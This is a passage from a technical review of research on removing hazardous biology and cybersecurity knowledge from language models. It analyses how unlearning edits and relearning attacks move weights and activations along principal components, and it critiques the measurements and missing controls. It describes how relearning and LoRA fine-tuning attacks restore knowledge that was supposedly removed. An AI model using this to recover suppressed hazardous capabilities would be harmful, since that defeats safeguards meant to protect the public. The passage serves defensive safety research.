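In layer 0, the three kinds of text are almost alike because the MLP receives vectors that depend mostly on the token itself, and common words dominate all three. By the middle layers, the leading components' share of the variance is 1.8 to 2.1 times as large in the forget set as in the retain set.

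The WikiText column helps to separate the effect of subject matter from other differences. In layer 9, on biology, the forget set's share of variance along these ten directions exceeds WikiText's by 16.2 points. It exceeds the share for biology web text by 13 points, so matching the subject removes only 3.2 points of the gap. The remaining difference could come from the hazardous content or from something else that distinguishes the forget set's 567 short sentences from web pages.

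The size of the effect varies widely between analyses. The first ten components hold 14.7 per cent of retain variance in layer 9 of Llama-3.2-3B but only 4.5 per cent in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, and their share of forget variance is 1.9 and 4.3 times as large, respectively. Nobody has measured how much of this gap comes from the different models and their sizes and how much from other differences in procedure. Only the direction of the effect is consistent, and two further measurements support it. The leading components align much more closely with the difference between the average forget and average retain activations, and forget sentences activate them more strongly.

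For layer 18 of Llama-3.2-3B, Sondej and colleagues label individual components with a value $\lambda$, which they define as forget variance divided by retain variance. On biology, $\lambda$ is 9.2 for the first component and 0.10 for the 400th. By that definition, retain variance would be ten times forget variance along the 400th component, yet they present that component as selective for the forget set. The label may be wrong, and the values may be plain variances. In layer 0, $\lambda$ is 0.023 for the 400th component, which would make retain variance 43 times forget variance. That would be surprising, because the two sets look so similar in that layer.

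### How fitting favours the forget set

All of these ratios have a built-in bias. PCA chooses components that maximise variance in the forget set, so the first $k$ components hold at least as much forget variance as any other $k$ perpendicular directions. It does not do the same for the retain set.

Another two-dimensional example shows the effect. The forget activations have variance 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. The retain activations have the same two variances along axes rotated by 45 degrees, so their variance along each original axis is 5. The first forget component holds 90 per cent of the forget variance and 50 per cent of the retain variance, a ratio of 1.8. For the second component the ratio is 0.2. If the researcher computes the components on the retain set instead, the numbers are the same with the two sets swapped, and the first component now looks specific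 to harmless text. One should expect a high ratio at the top of the list and a decline below it from almost any two texts that differ.

Chance adds a second bias when the same tokens serve both to compute the components and to measure variance along them. Imagine activations that truly vary by the same amount in all 4,096 directions, so that no direction is special. The biology forget set has roughly 11,000 tokens. For a sample of that size, a standard result in random matrix theory puts the largest variance that PCA would find at about

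$$\left(1+\sqrt{4096/11000}\right)^2 \approx 2.6$$

times the true value. Fresh text from the same source would have only the true variance along that direction, and the ratio would be 2.6 with no difference between the texts.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and PCA estimates strong components much more reliably than weak ones. A first-tier component on Llama-3.1-8B has about 79 times the average variance per direction, so this kind of noise can explain little of its ratio of 4.3. A last-tier component has only about twice the average, so noise alone could produce a ratio of 1.4. The evidence that components 300 to 400 are at all specific to the forget set is therefore weak.

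Counting tokens also overstates how much independent text the forget set contains, because the set restates each fact three times and a single model wrote all the sentences. A pathogen's name may recur in three nearly identical contexts and have a disproportionate effect on a component's direction. The retain documents are ordinary web pages by many writers. A token in a 20-word forget-set sentence also has far less text before it than most tokens in a web page, which could by itself alter its activation. Some of the leading forget components may reflect this narrow format more than hazardous content.

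One result limits how large these biases can be. With the same procedure and the same biology text, the ten strongest components in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B carried 18.6 per cent of the forget-set variance and 18.5 per cent of the retain-set variance, so fitting ten components does not automatically create a gap between the two sets. This comparison does not cover the weaker tiers.

### A control that would settle it

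The most direct control would split the forget facts into two halves, compute the components on one half, and report the variance on both halves and on the retain set. The gap between the two forget halves would measure the effect of fitting, and the gap between the unused half and the retain set would measure a real difference between the texts. The split has to be by fact, because splitting by sentence would put restatements of the same fact in both halves and hide much of the effect of fitting.

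Sondej and colleagues report no such column for held-out forget text. They repeated the tiered analysis with directions from the weight gradient and found that the ratio falls from 3.9 to 1.2, close to the 4.3 and 1.4 from activation PCA. In the attention projections of layer 10, it falls from 2.3 to 1.0. But the weight gradient comes from the same forget sentences, so the agreement between the two procedures doesn't remove the bias they share. Xiao and colleagues also compute their components from all the tokens in the forget set, so they have no unused forget text for the comparison.

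A second control would compute the components on the retain set and measure the variance of both texts along them. If retain text then had about 4 times the variance of forget text along the leading components, the tiered table would show little more than that the two texts differ. Sondej and colleagues decompose the retain set's weight gradient for the later variant of their method, but have not published the variances along those directions.

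Neither control would remove the difference in format. Removing it would require harmless text that matches the forget set sentence by sentence, which Sondej and colleagues have for two other forget sets. Their retain set for animal abuse keeps the wording of the harmful answers but replaces the harmful concept with a benign one. Their retain set for sycophancy pairs the same prompts with impartial replies. If a component carried several times more variance on one side of these pairs, the difference would be much harder to attribute to sentence length or style, but the published variance tables cover only biology and cybersecurity.

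## What the components encode

Measuring variance along a component does not show what kind of content the component represents. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from comparing individual facts before applying PCA.

### One fact and its neighbours

The 84 per cent similarity between the updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and its Spanish counterpart comes from a test that Sondej and Yang ran on Llama-3.2-1B without any training. Sondej and colleagues, who repeat the test, describe it as one forward and one backward pass per fact, with the loss applied only to the answer. If $G$ and $G'$ are the weight gradients of the two facts, the measure is

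$$\cos(G, G') = \frac{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}\,G'_{ij}}{\lVert G\rVert_F\,\lVert G'\rVert_F}$$

A small step of length $s$ along $G$ raises the loss on the French fact by $s\lVert G\rVert_F$ and the loss on the Madrid fact by $s\lVert G'\rVert_F\cos(G,G')$. The step therefore unlearns the Madrid fact "84% as strongly" only if the two gradients have the same length. If the Madrid gradient were half as long as the French one, the loss on the Madrid fact would rise 42% as much as the loss on the French fact.

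| Sentence compared with the French fact | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain (Madrid) | 84% |
| Fictional cities (Solitude, Edoras) | 37%, 19% |
| The French fact in German | 54% |
| The French fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The French fact in Russian | 16% |
| The French fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| What a substance contains, such as hydrogen in water | 7–10% |
| The nationality of Napoleon or Mozart | 4–12% |
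| "The library is quiet" | −1% |

For one token and one weight matrix, each gradient is an outer product, and the cosine splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g a^{\top}, g' a'^{\top}) = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(a, a')$$

For the product to be 84 per cent, both factors must be at least that large. The vector slices that Sondej and Yang plot are consistent with this. Across the capital-city sentences, the activations look almost identical, and the output gradients somewhat less so. They took these activations at the token just before the answer, and that token is the word "is" in both the sentence about France and the one about Spain. Most of the vector probably represents the word "is", the English language and the expectation of a city name, with only a small part distinguishing France from Spain.

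The translations support this explanation. Sondej and Yang point out that transfer is strong only in German and Spanish, where the words "ist" and "es" resemble "is". Portuguese is closely related to Spanish, and its version of the sentence contains both "capital" and "Paris", but the verb is "é" and the similarity is only 4 per cent. This counts against the guess that the model mostly forgets how to understand the English word "capital", which appears in an earlier account of the same effect, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*. A shared "is" isn't enough for transfer, though, since the sentence about the library also has one.

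The same progress report gives about 75 per cent for Italy and Rome, and shows no transfer to the false sentence "The capital of Italy is Paris". The true and false sentences are identical up to the answer, so their activations at that point are identical too. The difference must come from the output gradients, which depend on the answer, so filtering only the activations would miss some of what separates one fact from another.

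Similarities of 7 to 10 per cent between differently worded facts look minor, but they accumulate when an unlearning method adds up many facts. Suppose that the gradients of $n$ facts have equal length and that every pair has cosine $c$ because of one direction they all share. The fraction of the summed gradient's squared length in that direction is

$$\frac{nc}{nc + 1 - c}$$

For the 189 biology questions and $c = 0.08$, the shared direction accounts for 94 per cent of the sum's squared length, although it accounts for only 8 per cent of each fact's. A harmless fact with 8 per cent similarity to each hazardous fact would have 27 per cent similarity to their sum. Real facts share several directions to different degrees, but the calculation shows why content common to the forget set dominates the SVD of its weight gradient. It does not show whether harmless text also shares this content.

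### Masking rows and columns

If the unwanted part of an update were confined to certain weights, an unlearning method could leave those weights alone. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a filter of this kind in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. It changes a weight only where the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign.

Sondej and Yang compared filtering single weights with filtering whole rows and columns of one weight matrix. They again unlearned the French fact, and counted the effect of unlearning on the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris" as wanted transfer and the effect on the Madrid fact as disruption. They used a third fact, about Italy and Rome, as the control to determine what to remove. Disruption was 33 per cent of transfer when they filtered single weights, and 5 per cent when they filtered whole rows and columns.

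The structure of the gradient explains the difference. To first order, the change to weight $W_{ij}$ affects another fact in proportion to

$$G_{ij}\,G'_{ij} = (g_i g'_i)\,(a_j a'_j)$$

The output gradient factor depends only on the row and the activation factor only on the column, so disruption appears as horizontal and vertical stripes. The control fact's stripes lie in much the same rows and columns as those of the Madrid fact, but the pattern within them differs. A mask on individual weights copies the control's exact pattern, so it misses many of the weights that affect the Madrid fact. Removing a column sets one entry of the activation to zero, and removing a row does the same to the output gradient.

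The 5 per cent figure is probably optimistic for hazardous knowledge, because Italy is an almost perfect stand-in for Spain and no web page matches a hazardous fact that closely. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the wanted transfer remained after masking.

Sondej and Yang found that even this mask was too coarse because a model stores representations in superposition. A single entry of a vector helps encode several unrelated things, so deleting it removes part of each. They therefore used PCA, whose components can combine many entries, and projected out whole directions.

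### Reading components as words

A language model ends with an output head, a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that turns the final residual-stream vector into one score per vocabulary token. The inputs to the gate projection have the same dimension as that vector, so researchers can also multiply a component $v_k$ of those inputs by $W_{\text{out}}$ and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The sign of $v_k$ is arbitrary, and flipping it swaps the two lists.

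Sondej and colleagues did this for the gate projection of Llama-3.2-3B, with components computed on the forget set. Their published examples include the following.

| Subject | Layer | Component | Tokens at one end | Tokens at the other end, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0 | 3rd | the, a, in | viruses, viral, pathogens |
| Biology | 19 | 1st | virus, viral, RNA, protein | |
| Biology | 19 | 3rd | outbreaks, infection, epidemic | |
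| Cybersecurity | 21 | 1st | exploit, payloads, malicious | |
| Cybersecurity | 27 | 2nd | attacker, attackers, malicious | |
| Biology | 0 | 400th | Hend, avage, complement | |
| Biology | 21 | 400th | underlying, intent, umble | |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 400th | PLC, protect, Protection | |
| Cybersecurity | 21 | 400th | chor, urar, omat | |

In layer 0, the third component separates common English words from the vocabulary of the field. In later layers, the leading components correspond to broad subjects. The biology words could appear in any virology textbook, which supports the view that these components represent shared content. The cybersecurity words, such as "exploit" and "malicious", are narrower. They are typical of writing about attacks, including defensive writing, and much less typical of the general computing pages in the retain set. The cybersecurity components may therefore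 represent the hazardous subject itself, at a coarse level.

The 400th components mostly yield word fragments, except for the cybersecurity component in layer 0, where "PLC" could refer to the programmable logic controllers that run industrial machinery. Sondej and colleagues call the projection uninformative for low-variance components and warn that unreadable tokens do not imply harmless content. A component can represent something that no single token expresses, such as a relation between a gene and a laboratory method. The method also assumes that intermediate layers encode words the same way as the final layer, which the output head was trained to decode. The word lists are therefore weak evidence that leading components represent broad topics, and they provide no evidence about what the low-variance ones represent.

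### Reading components through sentences

To get around the limits of single tokens, Sondej and colleagues looked for the forget sentences that most strongly activate a component. They projected the vector at each sentence's last token onto the component and listed the three sentences with the largest absolute values. They did this for the first three components and the 400th, in layer 18 of Llama-3.2-3B and layer 23 of Qwen3-8B. Using the same four positions for both models and both subjects prevented them from picking components because they looked convincing.

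They conclude that leading components respond to broad themes and low-variance ones to niche details. The first component fits this description in three of the four cases. On biology, for example, its top sentences concern the history and general difficulty of biological attacks. The rest of the lists are more mixed:

- On Qwen, the second and third biology components rank sentences about the functions of individual viral proteins at the top, while the 400th ranks textbook facts there, such as which virus causes a named disease.
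- On Llama, the first cybersecurity component responds to flaws in particular software products, and the 400th to a past attack, an administrator's command and a general remark about program analysis.
- The examples of niche content that Sondej and colleagues cite in their discussion, a set of immune-signalling proteins and a byte pattern, do not appear in either model's published lists.

Ranking by absolute value may cause some of this confusion, because it mixes sentences from opposite ends of a component. The sample is also small, with only one low-variance component per case. More importantly, the test ranks only forget sentences, so it cannot show whether harmless text activates the same component. Sondej and colleagues rely on their own judgement that the retain set shares the broad themes but not the details.

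The values of $\lambda$ beside these sentences are probably eigenvalues, each giving a component's variance on the forget set, and not the variance ratios described in the caption, which would have filled that gap. The vocabulary lists use the same symbol without the caption's definition, and its values there always decrease with rank, which is required of eigenvalues but not of variance ratios. On biology in layer 18, $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 92 between the first component and the 400th. In the tiered analysis of the larger Llama model, forget variance per component fell by a factor of 38 between the first and last tiers, while the ratio of forget to retain shares fell by a factor of only about 3. The 92-fold fall is much easier to explain if $\lambda$ is a variance.

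If $\lambda$ is a ratio, it would contradict the claim that the 400th component is selective for the forget set. If it is an eigenvalue, it contains no information about the retain set, so the case for selectivity in this test depends entirely on how one interprets the sentences.

### Alignment with the forget-minus-retain difference

Sondej and colleagues compared the forget and retain sets using a steering vector, which is the mean activation on the forget set minus the mean activation on the retain set. Researchers use such vectors to push a model towards or away from a behaviour. Here the vector gives the direction in which hazardous text differs from harmless text on average. The team measured the absolute cosine between this vector and each component, and averaged it over the ten analysed components with the highest variance and the ten with the lowest.

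They also measured how strongly each set activates a component. For each text, they subtracted the mean activation used in the PCA from the last token's vector, projected the difference onto the component and took the absolute value. The forget/retain ratio below is this value for forget text divided by the value for retain text. Each range covers four layers and both subjects.

| Model | Alignment, high-variance relative to low-variance | Forget/retain ratio, high-variance | Forget/retain ratio, low-variance |
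|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25–67 times | 1.43–2.15 | 0.39–0.88 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 23–47 times | 1.20–1.48 | 0.33–0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27–75 times | 1.06–2.20 | 0.36–0.80 |

The caption gives the alignment as 20 to 67 times, but the table's highest value is 74.9, in the last layer of Qwen3-8B on cybersecurity. In all 24 combinations of model, subject and layer, forget text activates the high-variance components more strongly than retain text does, and the low-variance ones less strongly.

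The difference between the two sets should align somewhat more with the leading components, because typical differences between activations are larger where activations vary more. The eigenvalues give a rough estimate of how much more. A random vector with the forget set's covariance has an average absolute projection onto each component proportional to the square root of that component's variance. If $\lambda$ is a variance, the high-variance group in layer 18 of Llama-3.2-3B should then align at most $\sqrt{92} \approx 10$ times more than the low-variance group. The measured ratio on biology is 67, so the leading components align with the difference between the two sets much more than their variance alone would predict.

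This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that leading components are shared and low-variance components are forget-specific. A component specific to hazardous text should respond more to that text, but the low-variance components respond less to it. Sondej and colleagues conclude from the table that their method suppresses directions that "broadly distinguish forget from retain data". The tiered variance ratios stayed slightly above 1 even for components 300 to 400, but those ratios compared shares of each set's total variance, while this test compares the size of the projections. Part of the alignment may come from the difference between short sentences and web pages, which the test cannot separate from hazardous content.

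The claim could still hold in another sense. A leading component may reflect that a passage concerns dangerous pathogens, while the low-variance components may distinguish one fact about them from another. Harmless text would also vary along the low-variance components because it has its own details. Xiao and colleagues interpret the components in roughly this way, attributing topics and sentence patterns to the leading ones and the peculiarities of individual samples to the low-variance ones. They also take the mean direction to hold information shared by all the text, but they infer this from how removing it affects relearning and do not decode its content.

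Their definition suggests a way to test this. Let $a_k$ be an activation's coordinate along component $k$, with variance $\sigma_k^2$, and let $c$ be its context, such as a topic or document. The share of the variance that the context explains is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[a_k \mid c]\big)}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Xiao and colleagues argue that $\rho_k$ approaches 1 for dominant components and 0 for minor ones, but they report no measurements of it. Even a low value would not show whether a component encodes individual facts or only wording, since both can vary within a topic. The forget set could help distinguish the two because it states each fact in three ways. If each fact is treated as its own context, a component that encodes facts would have similar values on all three versions and a high $\rho_k$, while one that reflects wording would have a low $\rho_k$. The sentence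 lists provide only weak evidence, since on Llama's biology set, two of the three top sentences for the 400th component restate the same fact, but so do two of the three for the third component.

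## Where unlearning and relearning move the model

A principal component can explain much of the variance on hazardous text but matter little for unlearning if neither the unlearning edit nor a later attack changes the model along it. Sondej and colleagues check this by comparing the model's weights before and after each stage, and Xiao and colleagues do so by comparing its activations.

### The norm fraction

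Let $\Delta W$ be the change that unlearning or an attack makes to one weight matrix. Let the columns of $V$ be the $K$ analysed components of that matrix's inputs, sorted by forget variance, and let $V_k$ hold the first $k$ of them. The norm fraction is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\, V_k \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\, V \rVert_F^2}$$

The vector $\Delta W v_i$ is the change in the matrix's output for a unit input along component $v_i$. The formula adds the squared lengths of these vectors over the first $k$ components and divides by the same sum over all $K$. In the two-token example, the weight gradient was $\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the first coordinate stood for content that all biology text shares. If the two coordinates are the components, the first contributes 72 of the total 76, a norm fraction of 95 per cent. Setting the shared coordinate to zero before forming the update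 reduces the fraction to zero.

Sondej and colleagues use 400 components and mostly report the share of the first 50. To simulate an attack, they fine-tune a model on forget data for 50 steps and take the resulting change in the weights. They report one attack per model, not one per unlearned version, so the result shows where training on hazardous text changes the weights in general, not how an attacker repairs a particular edit.

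Sondej and colleagues compare the attack with four common unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NPO treats the forget texts as answers the model should avoid, and SimNPO is a variant that does not need the original model as a reference. UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They left out a fifth baseline, RMU, because it edits only one layer. Their own method, RepSelect, damps the leading components before updating the weights.

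The table gives the fraction of the norm in the first 50 components on the biology data. RepSelect has two values in some rows because Sondej and colleagues measured it once alongside the attack and once alongside the baselines.

| Model | Layer | Attack | Four baselines | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 34% | 33–41% | about 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | within 50–62% | within 50–62% | about 4% |
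| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 17% | 26–37% | 9%, 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 27% | 28–41% | 10%, 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 23% | 25–37% | 9%, 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 25% | 25–37% | 8%, 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | – | 28–36% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | – | 51–57% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | – | 54–59% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | – | 74–84% | 10% |

The baselines put about as much of their update into the leading components as the attack does, or more, and considerably more in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen3-8B, the baselines' share in these components increases with depth. Sondej and colleagues give a range of 25 to 60 per cent for the baselines on the two smaller models, which leaves out the last layer of Qwen3-8B.

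They conclude from these results that ordinary unlearning makes its changes where an attacker will overwrite them. The figures support part of this argument, but how much depends on what we would expect from an update with no special relation to the forgotten knowledge.

### How large is 34 per cent?

An update of equal size along all 400 components would have 12.5 per cent of its squared size in the first 50. For the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the share is 34 per cent, so each of the first 50 components receives, on average, 3.6 times as much of the squared update as each of the other 350. In layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B, where the share is 17 per cent, the ratio is only about 1.4.

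Although the attack's update is concentrated in this sense, most of the analysed part still lies outside the first 50 components on the Llama models, with 66 per cent outside on Llama-3.1-8B and 73 to 83 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen3.5-9B, at most half lies outside. An unlearning method that avoids the first 50 components is therefore still exposed to the attack, which also changes the weights along the other components.

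The norm fraction also excludes the part of an update outside the 400 components. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these components hold about 65 per cent of the forget variance. If the attack's update were divided in the same proportion, the first 50 components would receive about 22 per cent of the whole update. The equivalent share for RepSelect is harder to estimate, because the method damps only 512 directions and leaves the rest at full strength. Its 6 per cent is a share of what remains within the 400 components after damping, which may be a small part of the whole update. The gap between RepSelect and the attack would probably be wider if both figures were shares of the whole update.

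RepSelect's low score is not independent evidence for the theory, because it follows from the design. Suppose that the method damps the same weight gradient from which it took its directions. A direction with singular value $\lambda_i$ starts with size $\lambda_i$ in the gradient. RepSelect multiplies it by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$ on the input side and again on the output side, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value among the damped directions. The size that remains is

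$$\lambda_i \left(\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda_{\min}^2}{\lambda_i}$$

so the strongest directions end up with the smallest part of the update. Measured in its own basis, RepSelect must score below the even spread of 12.5 per cent, whatever an attacker does. The scores of 4 to 12 per cent in the activation basis confirm that the damping works as intended. Whether it makes the forgetting last is a question for the relearning tests.

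### A benchmark from the activations

The even spread is a weak baseline, because weight updates are built from activations, which are spread very unevenly across the components. If the output gradients were unrelated to the activations and to one another, the squared size of the update along each component would be proportional to the variance of the activations along it, ignoring the mean.

The tiered variances for layer 10 give an estimate of such an update's score. If variance is even within the third tier, the first 50 components hold about 50 per cent of the forget variance within the 400 components on Llama-3.1-8B, and about 55 per cent on Qwen3.5-9B. The attack's 34 per cent on Llama is below the estimate, and its 50 to 62 per cent on Qwen is close to it. The estimate is rough because real gradients are not random and change over 50 steps. But it shows that training on this text would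 concentrate the attacker's update in the leading components even if they had no special link to the forgotten facts, because the activations vary most in those directions.

On Llama, the first 50 components hold about 36 per cent of the retain variance within the 400, so by the same reasoning, fine-tuning on ordinary biology pages could score about as high as the attack. The published attack figures all come from forget text, so they can't confirm or rule this out. The missing control would take only another 50 steps of fine-tuning, this time on the retain set. A similar score would mean that any further training in biology, malicious or not, could disturb edits to the leading components.

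### Fewer components, adapters and attention

Sondej and colleagues also report the share of the first ten components on Llama-3.2-3B, where an even spread would give 2.5 per cent. For the attack, the share is 4.9 per cent in layer 0 and 8.4 to 12.1 per cent in the later layers, while for RepSelect it is 1.3 to 2.0 per cent. They describe the attack as 5 to 7 times more concentrated than RepSelect, but the values in the four layers give ratios from about 3 to 8. They also state that the gap widens at 50 components, which is true in percentage points (from 10.1 to 16.2 in layer 9), but the ratio in that layer falls from about 6 to 2.6.

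In the same measurements, the LoRA adapter that RepSelect uses for elicitation, which is also fine-tuned on the forget set, has only 13 to 16 per cent of its analysed norm in the first 50 components. This is barely more than an even spread would give, while the simulated attack has 17 to 27 per cent. A likely reason is that LoRA normally starts its input-side matrix from random numbers, which favour no direction, and brief training does not move it far. Whatever the reason, how concentrated an attacker's update is depends on how the attacker trains as well as on the text. Many people who fine-tune open models use LoRA to save memory, so the lower figure matters in practice. Eliciting the harmful behaviour first makes almost no difference to where RepSelect edits, as its score changes by at most half a percentage point when the adapter is left out.

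Sondej and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B whether the result depends on using activation PCA. The attack scores 32 per cent and RepSelect 8 per cent with directions from the weight gradient, compared with 34 and 6 per cent with activation PCA. The result is therefore not specific to activation PCA, although the two bases overlap so much that similar scores were likely.

In layer 10's attention, the attack scores 33 per cent on average across the query, key, value and output projections, almost the same as in the MLP, so the effect is not limited to MLPs. If input variance causes the concentration, any weight matrix whose inputs vary mostly along a few directions should show it.

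### Overlap is not reversal

Two updates can have the same norm fraction without affecting each other. The formula measures how much of an update acts on the leading input components, but not how the update changes the output. For the gate projection of Llama-3.1-8B, the part of an update that acts on 50 components contains 716,800 numbers (50 columns of 14,336). Unlearning and an attack could each put a third of their updates there and still change the outputs in unrelated ways, in which case the attack would leave the unlearning edit in place.

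A more direct test would compute the cosine between the unlearning update and the subsequent attack update, with both projected onto the leading components. A value near −1 would mean that the attack undoes the edit, and a value near 0 would mean that the two updates only share a subspace. Norm fractions from separate runs cannot provide this cosine. Xiao and colleagues get closer to measuring it by following the same model through both stages.

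### Change and Recovery Ratios

Xiao and colleagues record the MLP outputs on the forget set three times: for the original model ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after a relearning attack ($h_r$). They project all three onto the components $v_k$ of the original model and define two ratios:

$$\text{Change Ratio}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_j\rangle|}$$

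$$\text{Recovery Ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

The Change Ratio is component $k$'s share of the total movement during unlearning. The Recovery Ratio is the fraction of that movement that the attack reverses, where 1 means complete reversal and 0 means none.

Suppose an activation has coordinate 10 along a leading component. Unlearning moves it to 4, and the attack brings it back to 9.5. Along a low-variance component, the coordinate goes from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.85. If these are the only two components, the leading one has a Change Ratio of 6 out of 6.2, or 97 per cent, and a Recovery Ratio of 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent. The low-variance component has a Change Ratio of 3 per cent and a Recovery Ratio of 25 per cent.

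The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B resemble this example. Xiao and colleagues unlearned the model with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget text, and then ran a relearning attack. The leading components had by far the highest Change Ratios, and their Recovery Ratios were often above 90 per cent. Low-variance components changed little and had lower Recovery Ratios. They plot the results for each component, so the size of the gap can't be read as precisely as the values in the norm-fraction tables.

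The same pattern appeared when they repeated the measurement on the cybersecurity data with NPO, RMU and a loss borrowed from Sondej and Yang, with forget sets cut to 25, 50 and 75 per cent of their size, and with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64. The pattern therefore does not depend on one loss function or sample. In the theorems covered in the next section, they derive both ratios from the variance of each component.

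The accuracy figures suggest that movement along the leading components matters. On the cybersecurity questions, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 25.1 per cent, which is chance level. The attack raised it back to 57.0 per cent, even though many low-variance components stayed partly displaced. Either the changes along those components were too small to matter, or the model could answer without reversing them.

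### Limits of the two ratios

The leading components can have high Change Ratios even if unlearning does not single them out. If unlearning shrank every centred activation by 10 per cent, the leading components would still have the highest Change Ratios, because their coordinates are generally larger. Dividing each component's movement by that component's standard deviation would show whether unlearning changes the leading components more than their size alone predicts.

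The Recovery Ratio is less reliable for low-variance components because its denominator, the movement during unlearning, is small for them. A coordinate that moves by 0.01 during unlearning and drifts by 0.02 during the attack has a ratio of 2 or −2, depending on the direction of the drift. Such random drift can bring the average close to zero without any resistance to the attack. Reporting the absolute movement beside the ratio, or leaving out tokens with tiny denominators, would help separate resistance from noise.

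Xiao and colleagues also average over activations from the whole forget set, although the attacker trains on four fifths of its facts. Much of the measured recovery is therefore on text that the attacker has just supplied. The remaining fifth is better evidence of whether the unlearned model still contained the knowledge. Separate Recovery Ratios for the two groups would show whether the leading components return for both while the low-variance ones return only for the facts the attacker trained on.

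One of the repeated measurements seems to conflict with the results on the weights. CIR, the method of Sondej and Yang, removes the leading components of the activations and of the output gradients from each weight update. Yet in models unlearned with CIR, the MLP outputs still move mainly along their leading components, and relearning still reverses those movements most readily. Evidently, an edit that avoids the leading input directions can still change the outputs along their leading directions. The leading components of the output gradients need not match those of the outputs, and edits in earlier layers also change the inputs to later layers.

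CIR still makes relearning much less effective than using the same loss without CIR does. Concentration along the leading output components can therefore occur in both fragile and more robust models, so the pattern alone can't be used to predict how much knowledge an attacker will regain. The plots don't show whether the concentration is weaker with CIR, so Xiao and colleagues' explanation could still be correct.

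### Rotation and shift of the leading components

Both ratios use the original model's components as fixed axes. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also tested whether the axes themselves rotate. Their PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal component of a layer's activations in the original model and in the changed model. A value near 1 means that the main direction of variation has barely changed, and a value near 0 means that a nearly perpendicular direction has replaced it. They interpret −1 as a flip, although it describes the same axis as 1.

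PCA shift measures how far the average activation moves along the original model's first two components. To summarise it over $L$ layers, Xu and colleagues define the mean PCA distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{(\Delta m_{i,1})^2 + (\Delta m_{i,2})^2}$$

Here $\Delta m_{i,1}$ and $\Delta m_{i,2}$ are the changes in the average coordinate along the two components in layer $i$.

These measures detect different kinds of movement. If unlearning moves every token by the same amount along the first component, the similarity stays at 1 and the shift is large. If it pulls all tokens slightly towards their average along that component, the similarity and shift may not change, even though the Change Ratio is high. A PCA similarity near 1 is therefore consistent with the finding that unlearning acts mostly along leading components.

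Xu and colleagues worked mainly with Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and unlearned scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics rather than hazardous knowledge. They classified forgetting by whether it is reversible, meaning that relearning restores performance on the forget set, and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that unlearning also causes performance on the retain set to collapse.

After a single unlearning request, PCA similarity stayed near 1 in all layers, and relearning reversed the small shifts that occurred. A hundred successive unlearning requests using gradient ascent had more varied effects on Yi-6B. Its accuracy on the forget set was 78.9 per cent before unlearning.

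| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three learning rates nearly destroyed the model's performance on the forget set, so accuracy after unlearning did little to predict the effect of relearning. The PCA distance distinguished the cases before relearning began. Relearning removed 78 and 88 per cent of this distance at the two lower rates but only 21 per cent at the highest, where the model also remained useless on the retain set. Leading components therefore do not always recover. Xiao and colleagues found recovery above 90 per cent in models that still worked, but a large enough disturbance can prevent recovery by breaking the model.

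Relearning in these three runs used the forget set itself, so the model could have learned the material afresh. A further experiment, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, also tested relearning on other text. Unlearning reduced forget-set accuracy to zero and produced a distance of 31.7. Training on an equal amount of retain text raised accuracy to 75.9 per cent, and training on unrelated text raised it to 65.7 per cent. Unlearning at nearly the same learning rate had also cut retain accuracy from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, so much of this recovery may be in general language ability rather than in knowledge of particular documents.

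In that experiment, accuracy recovered as the model's average activations moved back along the first two components, regardless of the training text. Training on 10 per cent of the forget set gave an accuracy of 67.3 per cent at a distance of 8.5, and training on the full amount of unrelated text gave 65.7 per cent at 9.1. This pattern is what one would expect if displacement along those components had caused the failure, but general repair of the model could also produce both effects.

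The link between PCA distance and accuracy after relearning is weaker across different methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ produced a PCA distance of 2.6, and relearning brought accuracy to 77.2 per cent. NPO at 6 × 10⁻⁵ produced a distance of only 1.3, yet relearning brought accuracy to no more than 43.6 per cent. The distance covers only two components in each layer, so NPO may have made its lasting changes along other components. That would fit the claim that changes along low-variance components resist reversal, but Xu and colleagues did not measure those components.

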